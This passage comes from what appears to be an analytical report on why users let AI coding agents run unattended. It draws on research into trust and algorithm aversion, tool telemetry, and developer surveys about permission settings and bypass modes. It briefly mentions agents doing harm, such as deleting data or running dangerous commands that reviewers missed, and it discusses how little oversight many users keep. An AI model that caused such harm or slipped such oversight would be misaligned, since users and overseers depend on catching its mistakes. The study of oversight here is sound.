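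Calibration can fail in less obvious ways. If trust has low resolution, a large change in the machine's ability changes trust only slightly. A user with this kind of trust would hardly react to a new model that halves the error rate, even if trust governs their behavior. If trust has low specificity, a person trusts or distrusts the whole system without separating the parts that work from those that don't.

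Lee and See found that the level of reliability at which trust collapses varies by system, with studies putting it at 90%, 70% or 60%. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant one, and people went on relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. So trust may follow consistency and predictability more closely than the overall success rate. Rabanser and colleagues count both among the four parts of reliability. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites work suggesting that an automated aid below about 70 to 75% reliability can leave people worse off than no aid, though people often rely on flawed aids anyway to save effort for other tasks.

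Trust also reinforces itself. People can judge a machine that takes actions only by letting it act, so someone who starts out slightly distrustful keeps manual control and learns nothing about the machine's reliability, while someone slightly more trusting hands over control and usually sees it go well. Lee and See describe how such small differences can push people towards fully manual or fully automatic control. Huang and colleagues derived similar jumps from benefits and drawbacks alone, so a sharp divide between users who watch everything and those who don't watch at all would be consistent with both theories.

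As people come to trust automation, they monitor it less and so see fewer of the faults that might have reduced their trust. The harmful form of this is called automation complacency. But monitoring less is not always a mistake. Lee and See note that operators may be weighing the effort of monitoring against the probability of failure, as the break-even rule recommends. Distinguishing good judgment from overtrust requires knowing how often the automation fails and how much harm a failure does, as well as how much people monitor it.

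The basis of people's trust before they have any experience with a machine is less settled. Muir and Moray reported that trust began as faith in the machine and only later rested on its dependability and predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

### What people do after seeing an error

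People seem to lose more confidence in a machine than in a person when either makes a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and forecast how well real MBA students had done. They first saw how a statistical model performed on 15 applicants, how they themselves performed, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies, but people who had seen it perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

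If the same applied to agents, greater experience would make people less willing to leave them alone. But a later study by the same researchers suggests that people are more willing to use a model they know makes errors if they can change some of its estimates. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) told 288 people that a model's estimates of students' test percentiles were off by 17.5 points on average. When people had to accept the estimates unchanged, 32% chose to use the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 points, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 estimates.

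Participants who could move each estimate by up to 10 points moved it by only 4.7 on average. In a further study, the size of the permitted adjustment didn't affect how many people chose the model, and in another, people who could adjust its estimates didn't lose confidence in it when it erred. A little control made people accept the same errors from the same model. A vendor could therefore increase unattended use by adding a stop button or a way to undo changes, without making the agent more accurate. These studies don't show whether people would keep that control in working order when an agent runs unattended, because the participants looked at every estimate.

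Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) challenge the idea that people dislike algorithms to begin with in *Algorithm appreciation*. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgment, and among people with forecasting expertise. These results fit fairly well with findings of algorithm aversion if people start out willing to rely on a machine and become less willing after seeing it fail. Experienced developers should then be among the most reluctant to rely on agents, because they judge an agent against their own skill and see its mistakes daily.

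However, all these experiments are about forecasting, where nearly every answer is at least slightly wrong and people get feedback immediately. An agent's worst failures are infrequent and not always visible.

### Failures that most users have never seen

People are more willing to risk a rare loss when they learn about it from experience than when they read the odds. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues, 2004) compared two groups choosing between the same gambles. One group read descriptions of the gambles. The other learned about them by pressing buttons and watching the outcomes, as often as they liked, before making a choice that counted. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who read the odds and 28%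 of those who learned from experience.

Small samples explain much of the difference. People typically stopped after about 15 draws, split between two buttons. Someone who draws seven times from the risky button has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the large loss, so many people chose that button without having seen it. They also gave more weight to their most recent draws.

Agent users draw far more often, but the events that matter are much rarer. Suppose that 0.5% of an agent's runs do harm, independently of one another. After 200 runs, users have had one harmful run on average, but about 37% of them (0.995²⁰⁰) have had none, another 37% have had exactly one, and the remaining 26% have had two or more. Their opinions of the same agent will differ a great deal, even if they all reason well.

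The 37% of users who have 200 clean runs may also draw too strong a conclusion from them. Those runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate of harm above about 1.5%, which is three times the true rate. It takes 139 runs before half of users have had a harmful one, and 598 before 95% have.

The calculation so far assumes that users notice all the harm. Halving the rate of harm to 0.25% would raise the share of users who notice no harm in 200 runs from 37% to 61%. The share would rise just as much if the rate stayed the same but users noticed only half the harm. If they noticed 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers caught in Anthropic's experiment, 87% of users would believe after 200 runs that the agent had never caused harm. The testers were approving single commands, and users usually discover a deleted database eventually, so 87% is probably too high for severe harm.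 It could be too low for damage that is harder to notice, such as a security hole.

Research on algorithm aversion and rare events suggests that people react too strongly to small errors they see often and too weakly to disasters they haven't seen. If so, an update that fixed the everyday mistakes but not the rare catastrophes would increase unattended use without making the worst outcome less likely. Published accounts of disasters may counter this effect, since the people who read the odds in Hertwig's experiment were the more cautious group. However, the account of Summer Yue's lost inbox is vivid but doesn't include how often such losses happen.

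### Studies of coding tools and agents

Researchers have begun to apply acceptance models to AI coding tools. Choudhuri and colleagues summarize these studies and report that habitual use and compatibility with a developer's existing workflow strongly predict adoption, and that trust is a recurring factor. One study they cite found that developers preferred tools with less autonomy, although more experienced developers were more open to autonomous ones.

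Their own survey addressed supervision more directly by asking 448 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI involved over the next one to three years. In 74% of 1,535 answers, the most autonomy a developer would accept still required a person's approval before the work took effect. Another 10% would let the AI proceed unless someone objected, and 16% would accept full automation. Developers with more AI experience or a greater tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, and those who identified strongly with a task accepted less. The value they placed on the task made no measurable difference. The simplest break-even rule predicts this, but an important task usually brings both a larger gain and a larger loss, and the survey can't separate their effects.

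The measured factors explained only 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Adding stable differences between individual developers raised this to 49%, so the survey did not measure most of what distinguishes cautious developers from bold ones. Choudhuri and colleagues chose not to ask whether developers thought the AI could do the work, so the survey can't test the reliability explanation.

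A survey of everyday tasks did include trust. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) showed 289 American adults nine scenarios each, drawn from 45 uses of agents such as booking travel or suggesting diagnoses. People wanted more automation when they trusted the agent more, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. They wanted less when they thought automation would make the task less fulfilling. Trust and expected savings each made a difference with the other held constant, which fits neither explanation on its own. As in the Microsoft survey, people were stating preferences about described situations, and they may behave differently under a real deadline.

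### Predictions for unattended agents

Each body of research implies a different reason for unattended use to grow, and a different result that would count against it.

| Research | Unattended use should grow when | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance models | Users believe that not watching improves their work | Users who see no benefit leave agents alone just as often |
| Diffusion economics | An unattended run is worth more, for instance because more tasks are waiting | People with one task at a time take it up as fast as people with twenty |
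| Trust in automation | Users trust the agent more than their own ability | Confident users who distrust the agent leave it alone |
| Algorithm aversion | Users see fewer errors or gain some way to correct them | Users see more errors, get no new control and carry on |
| Rare failures | Users accumulate runs without noticing harm | Users with long clean records watch as closely as those who have had a disaster |

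In the research on trust, algorithm aversion and rare failures, the agent's errors directly affect behavior, but only if people notice them. If measured reliability improved in ways that users couldn't notice, none of the five lines of research would predict much change in behavior. Four of them also allow unattended use to grow while reliability stays the same, because users have more work waiting, get a new undo button, have a low opinion of their own skill or are lucky.

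Social influence in the unified model and the seed campaign Sutch describes suggest that employers and vendors can also produce growth in unattended use that looks like users' free choice. If so, use should differ between workplaces or products in ways that neither users' opinions nor their gains can explain.

Rare failures also make it harder to tell why users steadily grant agents more autonomy as they gain experience. A user who has noticed no harm in 200 runs has some reason to think the agent more reliable than they did after ten, even if the agent has not changed. They may grant more autonomy because of this confidence or because the work has become more valuable. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether users who have experienced a serious failure grant less autonomy than equally experienced users who have not.

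## How much autonomy do users actually grant, according to tool records?

Companies that sell agents can see which permission settings their customers use, how long each run lasts and when somebody stops it. This telemetry, or usage data recorded by the tool, shows what people do rather than what they say they would do. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions from two sources. One was Claude Code, a single product used mostly for programming, which provided whole sessions. The other was Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build their own agents on its models. The API data covered a wider range of work but included only separate tool calls, such as a single command or file edit.

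### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the increase may come from users gradually setting up the product the way they prefer, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users stopped it in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

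Part of this increase may occur because users without permission prompts can refuse a bad command only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people caught fewer mistakes overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Both curves average over everyone with a given amount of experience, so the extra interruptions might come mostly from sessions that still had prompts.

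Users who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so these users averaged about five sessions a day. People who dislike a tool tend to abandon it, and those who remain may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users auto-approve everything and the other 80 never do. If all of the 20 stay but only a third of the 80, the share of auto-approvers rises from 20% to 43% without anyone changing a setting. The real difference in departure rates is probably smaller, but it could explain some of the observed rise.

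There is some evidence that people who keep using agents differ from those who stop. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers while the company introduced Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot CLI. Engineers' coding activity predicted continued use better than demographics did. People who write a lot of code also lose more time to approval prompts, so a group of heavy users would include many people who auto-approve actions even if nobody's trust had grown.

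### Do longer turns come from better models?

The median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the increase applies to only a small minority of turns.

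The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas Anthropic would expect jumps if autonomy depended purely on capability. The company suggests that experienced users were also gaining trust and attempting more ambitious work, and that the product was improving. The smooth rise is a fair argument against capability as the only cause, but it doesn't show how much capability contributes, since users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do.

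Turn length has not grown smoothly everywhere. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code telemetry from the company's clients in spring 2026. With Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, the next model, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90, within the earlier range. Jellyfish thinks that users explore a new model and gain trust in it until the length of their runs stabilises. The temporary rise may also have occurred because the first people to switch had the longest jobs.

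Changes in who uses a product can also move the percentile. Suppose experienced users produce half of all turns and 0.2% of their turns exceed 45 minutes, while newcomers' turns never do. Then 0.1% of all turns exceed 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If newcomers later produce two-thirds of turns, only 0.067% of all turns exceed 45 minutes and the percentile drops, although nobody has changed their behavior. Claude Code was gaining users throughout the study, so the percentile may have risen more steeply among established users than the published curve shows.

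The same effect may explain why the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the user base doubled by mid-February. Anthropic also suggests that people switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays. If hobby projects lengthened turns over the holidays, they probably also contributed to the peak in early January, but they can't explain the whole rise, which began in the autumn.

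The main independent record comes from a Stanford paper, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool and made the logs public. They repeated several of Anthropic's measurements on the Claude Code sessions.

| Record | Period | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
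| Anthropic, turns | October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues, turns | January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research, whole sessions | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

In all the records, most runs are very short and a few are very long. Not all of them show a steady upward trend, since the longest turns in the Stanford data fluctuate in length from month to month. That fluctuation may be noise, because if Claude Code accounts for the same share of prompts as of sessions, the longest 0.1% amounts to only about 160 turns over the whole period.

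### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Figures from Anthropic's own staff support the reliability explanation better than the curve of turn lengths does. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. This is what we would expect if people step in less because the agent needs less correction. Inattention could also reduce interventions, but it is unlikely to double the success rate.

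But the staff may have become better at giving instructions over those months. Claude also judged how hard each task was and whether it succeeded, and Anthropic has an interest in a good result. The doubling is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because an agent that improves from 20% to 40% still fails most of the time, while one that improves from 45% to 90% might be worth leaving unattended.

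The open-source developers let agents write more of their code but corrected them about as often as before. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after 45.7%. Both rates stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026. SWE-chat (2026), the project's website, reports that the share of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from 18.3% in February to 52.6% in early September.

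This fits the usefulness explanation, but it doesn't rule out that agents improved, because developers may have moved on to harder tasks. The population also changed, from 205 code repositories in the April data release to 707 in September. A small language model labeled which messages were objections, and its labels matched human ones in 79% of test cases. Developers objected in nearly half of all turns, which is a form of oversight, so a developer who lets an agent write all the code may still be supervising it.

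Users often interrupted the agent when it presented a finished plan. This step makes up 0.1% of the agent's tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Many users apparently check the plan before any code changes and pay less attention afterwards. Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's data, the agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and the company presents these stops as an important kind of oversight. The Stanford data suggest that users shouldn't rely on the agent to ask.

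### Does a deployment overhang exist?

Anthropic takes the smooth growth and its staff's results as signs of a "deployment overhang", or unused capacity for autonomy. It also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. At the time, the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

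The five-hour and 42-minute figures measure different things, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's figure is the time a human would need, while the 42-minute figure is how long the agent runs in a turn, and an agent may do five hours of human work in much less time. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences. A turn may also be short because the user had a small task.

A 50% success rate is also a poor standard for what a model can handle alone. By the break-even arithmetic, an agent that fails half the time is worth leaving unattended only if a success does more good than an uncaught failure does harm. That may be true of a disposable prototype but not of a payroll system. How much autonomy a model can handle therefore depends on the task and on how much loss the user can bear.

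The staff figures show better results with fewer interventions, but they don't establish an overhang either, because the models improved over the same months and the earlier interventions may have been necessary at the time. A direct test would give the same model the same tasks, randomly vary how much freedom it has, and compare the results, including the work needed to fix mistakes. If the agents with more freedom did as well, the tighter limits were unnecessary. The telemetry makes an overhang plausible in some uses, but it contains no such comparison.

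### What people do with their permission settings

Settings show whether the agent had to ask for permission during a turn, which the turn's length doesn't. When Anthropic announced a new default for Claude Code in August 2026, it published figures from June. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some time used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

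The 62% includes both people who spend most of their sessions in bypass mode and people who once stopped the prompts for a harmless command. The 25% is a better guide to current practice, though one person can start many sessions. It doesn't show that people had become more cautious since the earlier figure of 40% auto-approval among experienced users. That figure counts all sessions without manual approval, including those where users had set broad rules, while the June figure counts only sessions that began in bypass mode.

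Many of the approval rules permit more than they seem to. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that allow an interpreter such as Python or Node. Allowing an interpreter permits nearly as much, because a Python script can delete files or send data over the internet, so a user who thinks they have approved one tool may have approved almost everything. It isn't clear whether the percentages are of all command-line users or only of those who wrote rules.

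UpGuard (2026), a security company, found the same kinds of rules in 18,470 Claude Code permission files that developers had left in public repositories. The files let the agent run any Python script in 14.5% of cases, run the command that deletes files in 22.2%, and push code to a shared repository in 19.7%. Only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action. These developers may not be typical, since people usually keep such settings private, and UpGuard has a commercial interest in reporting security risks, but the counts themselves are straightforward.

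UpGuard also explains how such rules accumulate. When a user keeps allowing similar commands, Claude Code offers to add a rule, which may cover the command with any arguments. The user may accept it to get on with the work and never look at it again. Accepting the rule is a choice, but hardly a considered judgement of the agent's reliability, especially as users approve at least 93% of prompts anyway. Users who add rules or turn on bypass mode may also still be watching the agent. The published figures don't separate bypass sessions in a container, where Anthropic recommends using the mode, from sessions on a machine with valuable files.

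### Longer tasks and more agents in Codex

Johnston and colleagues analysed records from OpenAI's Codex in June 2026. The records contain more about the work people delegate than about the permissions they grant. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June. But fewer than 1% of active ChatGPT or Codex users on personal plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of those on business plans and almost everyone at OpenAI.

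The estimates of delegated task size come from a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data. A language model estimated how long an experienced person would need to complete each request without AI. The share of active users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The share with a request over one hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

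OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the study, calls these estimates directional rather than exact. The researchers checked the method on 1,000 competitive programming problems, where its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. The method can therefore tell small tasks from large ones, but contest problems are much shorter than a day's work, so this check provides little evidence of its accuracy on eight-hour tasks.

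The measure also rises when people use Codex more. If one request in 500 represents over eight hours of work, someone who makes ten requests a month has a 2% chance of making at least one that large, compared with 26% for someone who makes 150. A 15-fold increase in requests per user could therefore produce roughly the reported growth even if the typical request stayed the same. An increase that large seems unlikely, so people probably did delegate bigger tasks, but the roughly twelvefold growth in the share of users making such requests may exaggerate how much the typical request changed.

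A user who delegates eight hours of human work may still approve the plan, watch the agent and review every file at the end. The estimate is based on what users asked for, so the agent may have stopped after ten minutes or failed. Johnston and colleagues also found that the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Users seem to delegate the broad job first and then ask for narrower changes.

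Anthropic's data on whether people oversee complex tasks more closely differ by product. In Claude Code, people interrupted more often on harder tasks, and the agent asked more questions. On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. Two possible reasons are that approving each step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of them, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex work. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper limits. Some customers may also review the finished work, which the API can't record.

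Running agents in parallel is stronger evidence that some steps go unwatched. The earlier figures on concurrent agents suggested that this is common at OpenAI and much less so elsewhere. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours in total. At the 99th percentile, employees averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to almost three agents running around the clock, which is too much for anyone to follow step by step. Among outside users, daily running time at the 99th percentile started much lower and grew during the study by about 25% on business plans and 50% on personal ones.

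Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on model capability, usage should be similar wherever the same model is available. Usage differs greatly between OpenAI's staff and its customers, which is evidence against capability as the sole driver, and this comparison avoids the problem of changes over time. OpenAI's staff have training, no usage limits and strong encouragement from their employer. But the same model can also be more reliable in one workplace than another, for instance because it has access to the right files or receives better instructions. The gap therefore shows that context matters, but not whether it affects usage through usefulness, reliability or the employer.

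### Do experts keep more control?

In Claude Code, people who know more about a task seem to give the agent more to do, although research on algorithm aversion suggested that experienced developers would be among the most reluctant to rely on agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each message led to about eight actions by the agent when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made most of both kinds of decisions.

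Claude rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. A novice's message typically led to five actions and an expert's to 12, or 140% more. Much of this gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert.

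Experts may give the agent longer runs because it works better for them. By Anthropic's strictest measure, which requires evidence such as passing tests or committed code, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33% of those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, the success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. The agent's reliability thus depends partly on the user's skill, and experts who delegate more may be responding to fewer failures, a better chance of rescuing a failure, or both.

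However, the expertise scale is partly circular. Claude judged expertise in part by how precisely people framed their instructions and what they asked the agent to verify. Precise instructions can produce longer chains of actions and better results even when the person giving them has no deeper knowledge. We also can't tell from the number of actions whether the user watched them.

Anthropic estimates, by comparing sessions with freelance job postings, that the value of the average session rose by 27% over the seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the same period. If perceived usefulness drives unattended use, more valuable work should accompany longer runs, as it did here. But better models could have made both possible, and the value estimates are coarse.

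### Unattended work that the records miss

Much of the telemetry leaves out the runs most likely to be unattended. Anthropic's figures on turn length, approval and expertise cover interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity and that the company still has to develop a way to measure it. Johnston and colleagues also exclude turns in batch scripts from their daily running times. Scheduled jobs like Holloran's, which start without anyone at the keyboard, would probably not appear in these statistics. If such jobs are spreading, the interactive figures understate the growth of unattended use.

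Other records can make supervised work look unattended. Jellyfish Research classes supervision as low when the human is active for no more than 30% of a turn's time, and 83% of the longest turns meet that threshold. But Jellyfish defines a turn as a stretch of agent activity between human inputs, so a long turn has little human activity almost by definition. Someone who reads the agent's output for an hour without giving any input counts as absent. Some of the long runs also involved little work. One agent spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process to finish, and another only ran a routine check every ten minutes.

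The Stanford logs may also leave out failed work. They become public only when a developer commits code, so sessions whose results the developer threw away may never appear. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each deserved a score of zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100. The missing sessions would include some of the most useful ones for testing whether unattended use follows reliability or perceived usefulness, because the agent failed badly and the user then had to decide whether to leave it alone again.

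## What do developers say about trust, and what would make them grant more autonomy?

Usage records show when people turned off permission prompts, but not whether they did so because they trusted the agent, which researchers can ask in surveys. If unattended use follows reliability, the developers who let agents run unattended should be the ones who trust them, and trust should have grown as the practice spread.

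Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the biggest of these surveys. It licenses its archive of human-written answers to AI developers and also promotes the archive as a check on AI's mistakes, so the company benefits both when programmers use AI and when they doubt it.

### Trust in AI output

About 49,000 people answered Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. According to Tech Brew (2025), 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year before, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. The share who trusted it fell to 33% in the survey's main results, though Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports 29%. The most common complaint, shared by 45%, was that answers were almost right, and 66% said they were spending more time fixing such code. Yet 69% agreed that agents had made them more productive.

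Use of AI tools grew while trust in them fell, which is hard to explain if people adopt AI because it makes fewer errors. Trust may have fallen because newcomers were more sceptical than early users, or because regular use exposed people to more mistakes, as research on algorithm aversion would predict. Either way, usefulness explains the growth in use better than reliability does. But the trust question covered AI tools in general rather than agents specifically, and people who use a tool they distrust may check everything it produces.

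Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31% in 2025. The increase may not reflect a real rise in trust, because the answer options changed. Respondents in 2025 rated how much they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, while those in 2026 chose the conditions under which they trust the output.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
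|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone except those who don't trust AI for most tasks and those who are unsure or don't use it. A developer who expects mistakes and therefore checks every line would probably have reported distrust in 2025, but could pick the first answer in 2026 without having changed their mind. Counting only the 22.9% who trust AI for "many tasks" would make trust appear to have fallen. Neither comparison measures a trend. The share of respondents with a favorable view of AI tools fell from 72% to 60% in 2025 and was 62% in 2026, which doesn't suggest that opinions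 changed much between 2025 and 2026.

Our World in Data, which republishes some of the survey's figures, warns that respondents choose to take part and that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. It also notes that the question about using AI was reworded in 2026, so even the figures on use are hard to compare across years.

The 2026 answers are more informative as a snapshot. Almost half of respondents say their trust depends on how easily they can check the output. A developer in this group might let an agent run overnight if good tests could check the result. AI use follows a similar pattern. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know and 61% use it to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, where mistakes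 do more harm.

Google's DORA programme, which studies how organisations build and release software, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). In the survey, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% thought it had made them more productive, but only 24% trusted the quality of its output a lot or a great deal. Another 46% trusted it somewhat, and 30% a little or not at all. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the distrust.

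Trust still seems to matter among individuals. DORA's respondents who trusted AI more also relied on it more and turned to it more readily when they had a problem. These three answers were so closely related that DORA merged them into one measure of adoption. DORA suspects that trust and use reinforce each other. The merged measure can't show which comes first, but trust could help determine who uses AI most, even though average trust is low.

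### How many developers let agents finish alone?

DORA also asked about an "agent mode", which it described as "AI autonomously operating in the background, possibly making changes without direct oversight". This is close to unattended autonomy. Most respondents (61%) never used it, and about 17% used it at least once a day.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on a smaller, more recent survey from April 2026. Agent use had risen from 31% to 59% in a year, but 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, adds that daily use had risen from 14% to 37%, and that 60% said their agents couldn't make system changes without approval.

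The 1,100 respondents had answered an open call, Stack Overflow's *Human input needed* (2026), which invited readers to report, among other things, whether they let agents run autonomously. Such a call appeals most to people who already use agents, so part of the increase from 31% to 59% may come from the change in sample.

The 63% who said they rarely or never let an agent finish a task alone may include people who don't use agents. If non-users answered the question and all said "never", they account for 41 of the 63 percentage points. The other 22 points come from agent users, who make up 59% of respondents, so only 37% of users rarely or never let an agent finish alone. If only users answered, that share is 63%. In both cases, a large minority of agent users, and possibly a majority, let agents finish tasks alone at least sometimes.

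Salivio calls concern about reliability the biggest limit on autonomy, since 82% of respondents worried about the accuracy of agents' information. This supports the reliability explanation, but the overlap between worried respondents and the 37% who let agents finish alone at least sometimes is evidence against it. If both figures cover the same people, at least 19% of respondents were in both groups, so at least half of those who let agents finish alone were worried about accuracy. Some of them may have reserved unattended runs for work where errors do little harm, but they did not wait until they stopped expecting errors.

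### Which work would developers hand over?

Surveys about agents in general don't show the large differences between kinds of work. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 448 Microsoft developers, who still required a person's approval in about three in four answers. The researchers also compared the autonomy that developers accept for different tasks. They emailed 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses. After removing incomplete and careless responses, they kept those in which developers explained in their own words where AI should play the biggest role and what it should not handle.

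Three language models from different companies then sorted each answer by the highest level of autonomy the developer would tolerate, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Two researchers recoded a sample and agreed closely with the models. The published shares count answers that fell between two levels at the lower level, so they may slightly overstate developers' caution.

| Kind of work | Typical level accepted | Odds of accepting more autonomy, relative to development |
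|---|---|---|
| Quality and risk, such as testing and security | 3 | 1.67 |
| Development, such as coding and fixing bugs | 3 | 1 |
| Infrastructure and operations | 3 | 0.79 (not a clear difference) |
| Design and planning | 2 | 0.42 |
| Learning, communication, mentoring and documentation | 2 | 0.33 |

At level 2 the AI only suggests, and at level 3 it produces work that takes effect once a person approves it. Developers also distinguished routine work from judgment within each category. Many would let AI generate tests or run security scans by itself, but wanted the final say in code review. One participant was wary of letting AI lead the design work because a mistake there could derail a whole project, which is the kind of reasoning the break-even rule recommends. Mentoring ranked low because participants thought a person should do it, and a lower error rate wouldn't change their minds.

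Choudhuri and colleagues also analysed two steps on the scale separately. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to allow one of these, the step from level 2 to level 3. For a developer with a 50% chance of allowing it, feeling one standard deviation more accountable would lower that chance to about 45%.

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters more for unattended use, because at level 4 the AI's work takes effect unless somebody objects. In the survey, 26% of answers went beyond level 3. From that baseline, the chance that a developer would allow the step would fall to about 22% if they identified one standard deviation more strongly with the task. It would rise to about 30% if the task were one standard deviation more demanding, about 31% with an equivalent increase in the developer's experience with AI, and about 34% with an equivalent increase in their tolerance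 for risk. These effects are modest, and several are only just statistically significant.

The effect of demanding work supports one version of the usefulness explanation, that people stop supervising because their attention is worth more elsewhere. One participant who accepted full automation loved coding but had too much work to keep doing it themselves. The effect of identity fits neither explanation. Another participant didn't want to give the AI a design and let it write all the code, because solving the programming problems was the part they enjoyed. A more reliable or more productive agent would give this developer little reason to hand over the coding.

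### Checking the code but not the actions

Microsoft's developers described what they would accept in future. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) instead asked 203 people who already used coding agents what they did in a typical recent month. Four in five respondents used Claude Code. The researchers ran the survey in August and September 2026, recruiting through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, most because the respondent had finished implausibly fast.

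Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Just over half gave testing and documentation a 4 or 5, and 34% gave planning a 4 or 5, which roughly matches the Microsoft results. Security and compliance ranked second lowest at 39%, although the Microsoft developers had been fairly relaxed about security scans.

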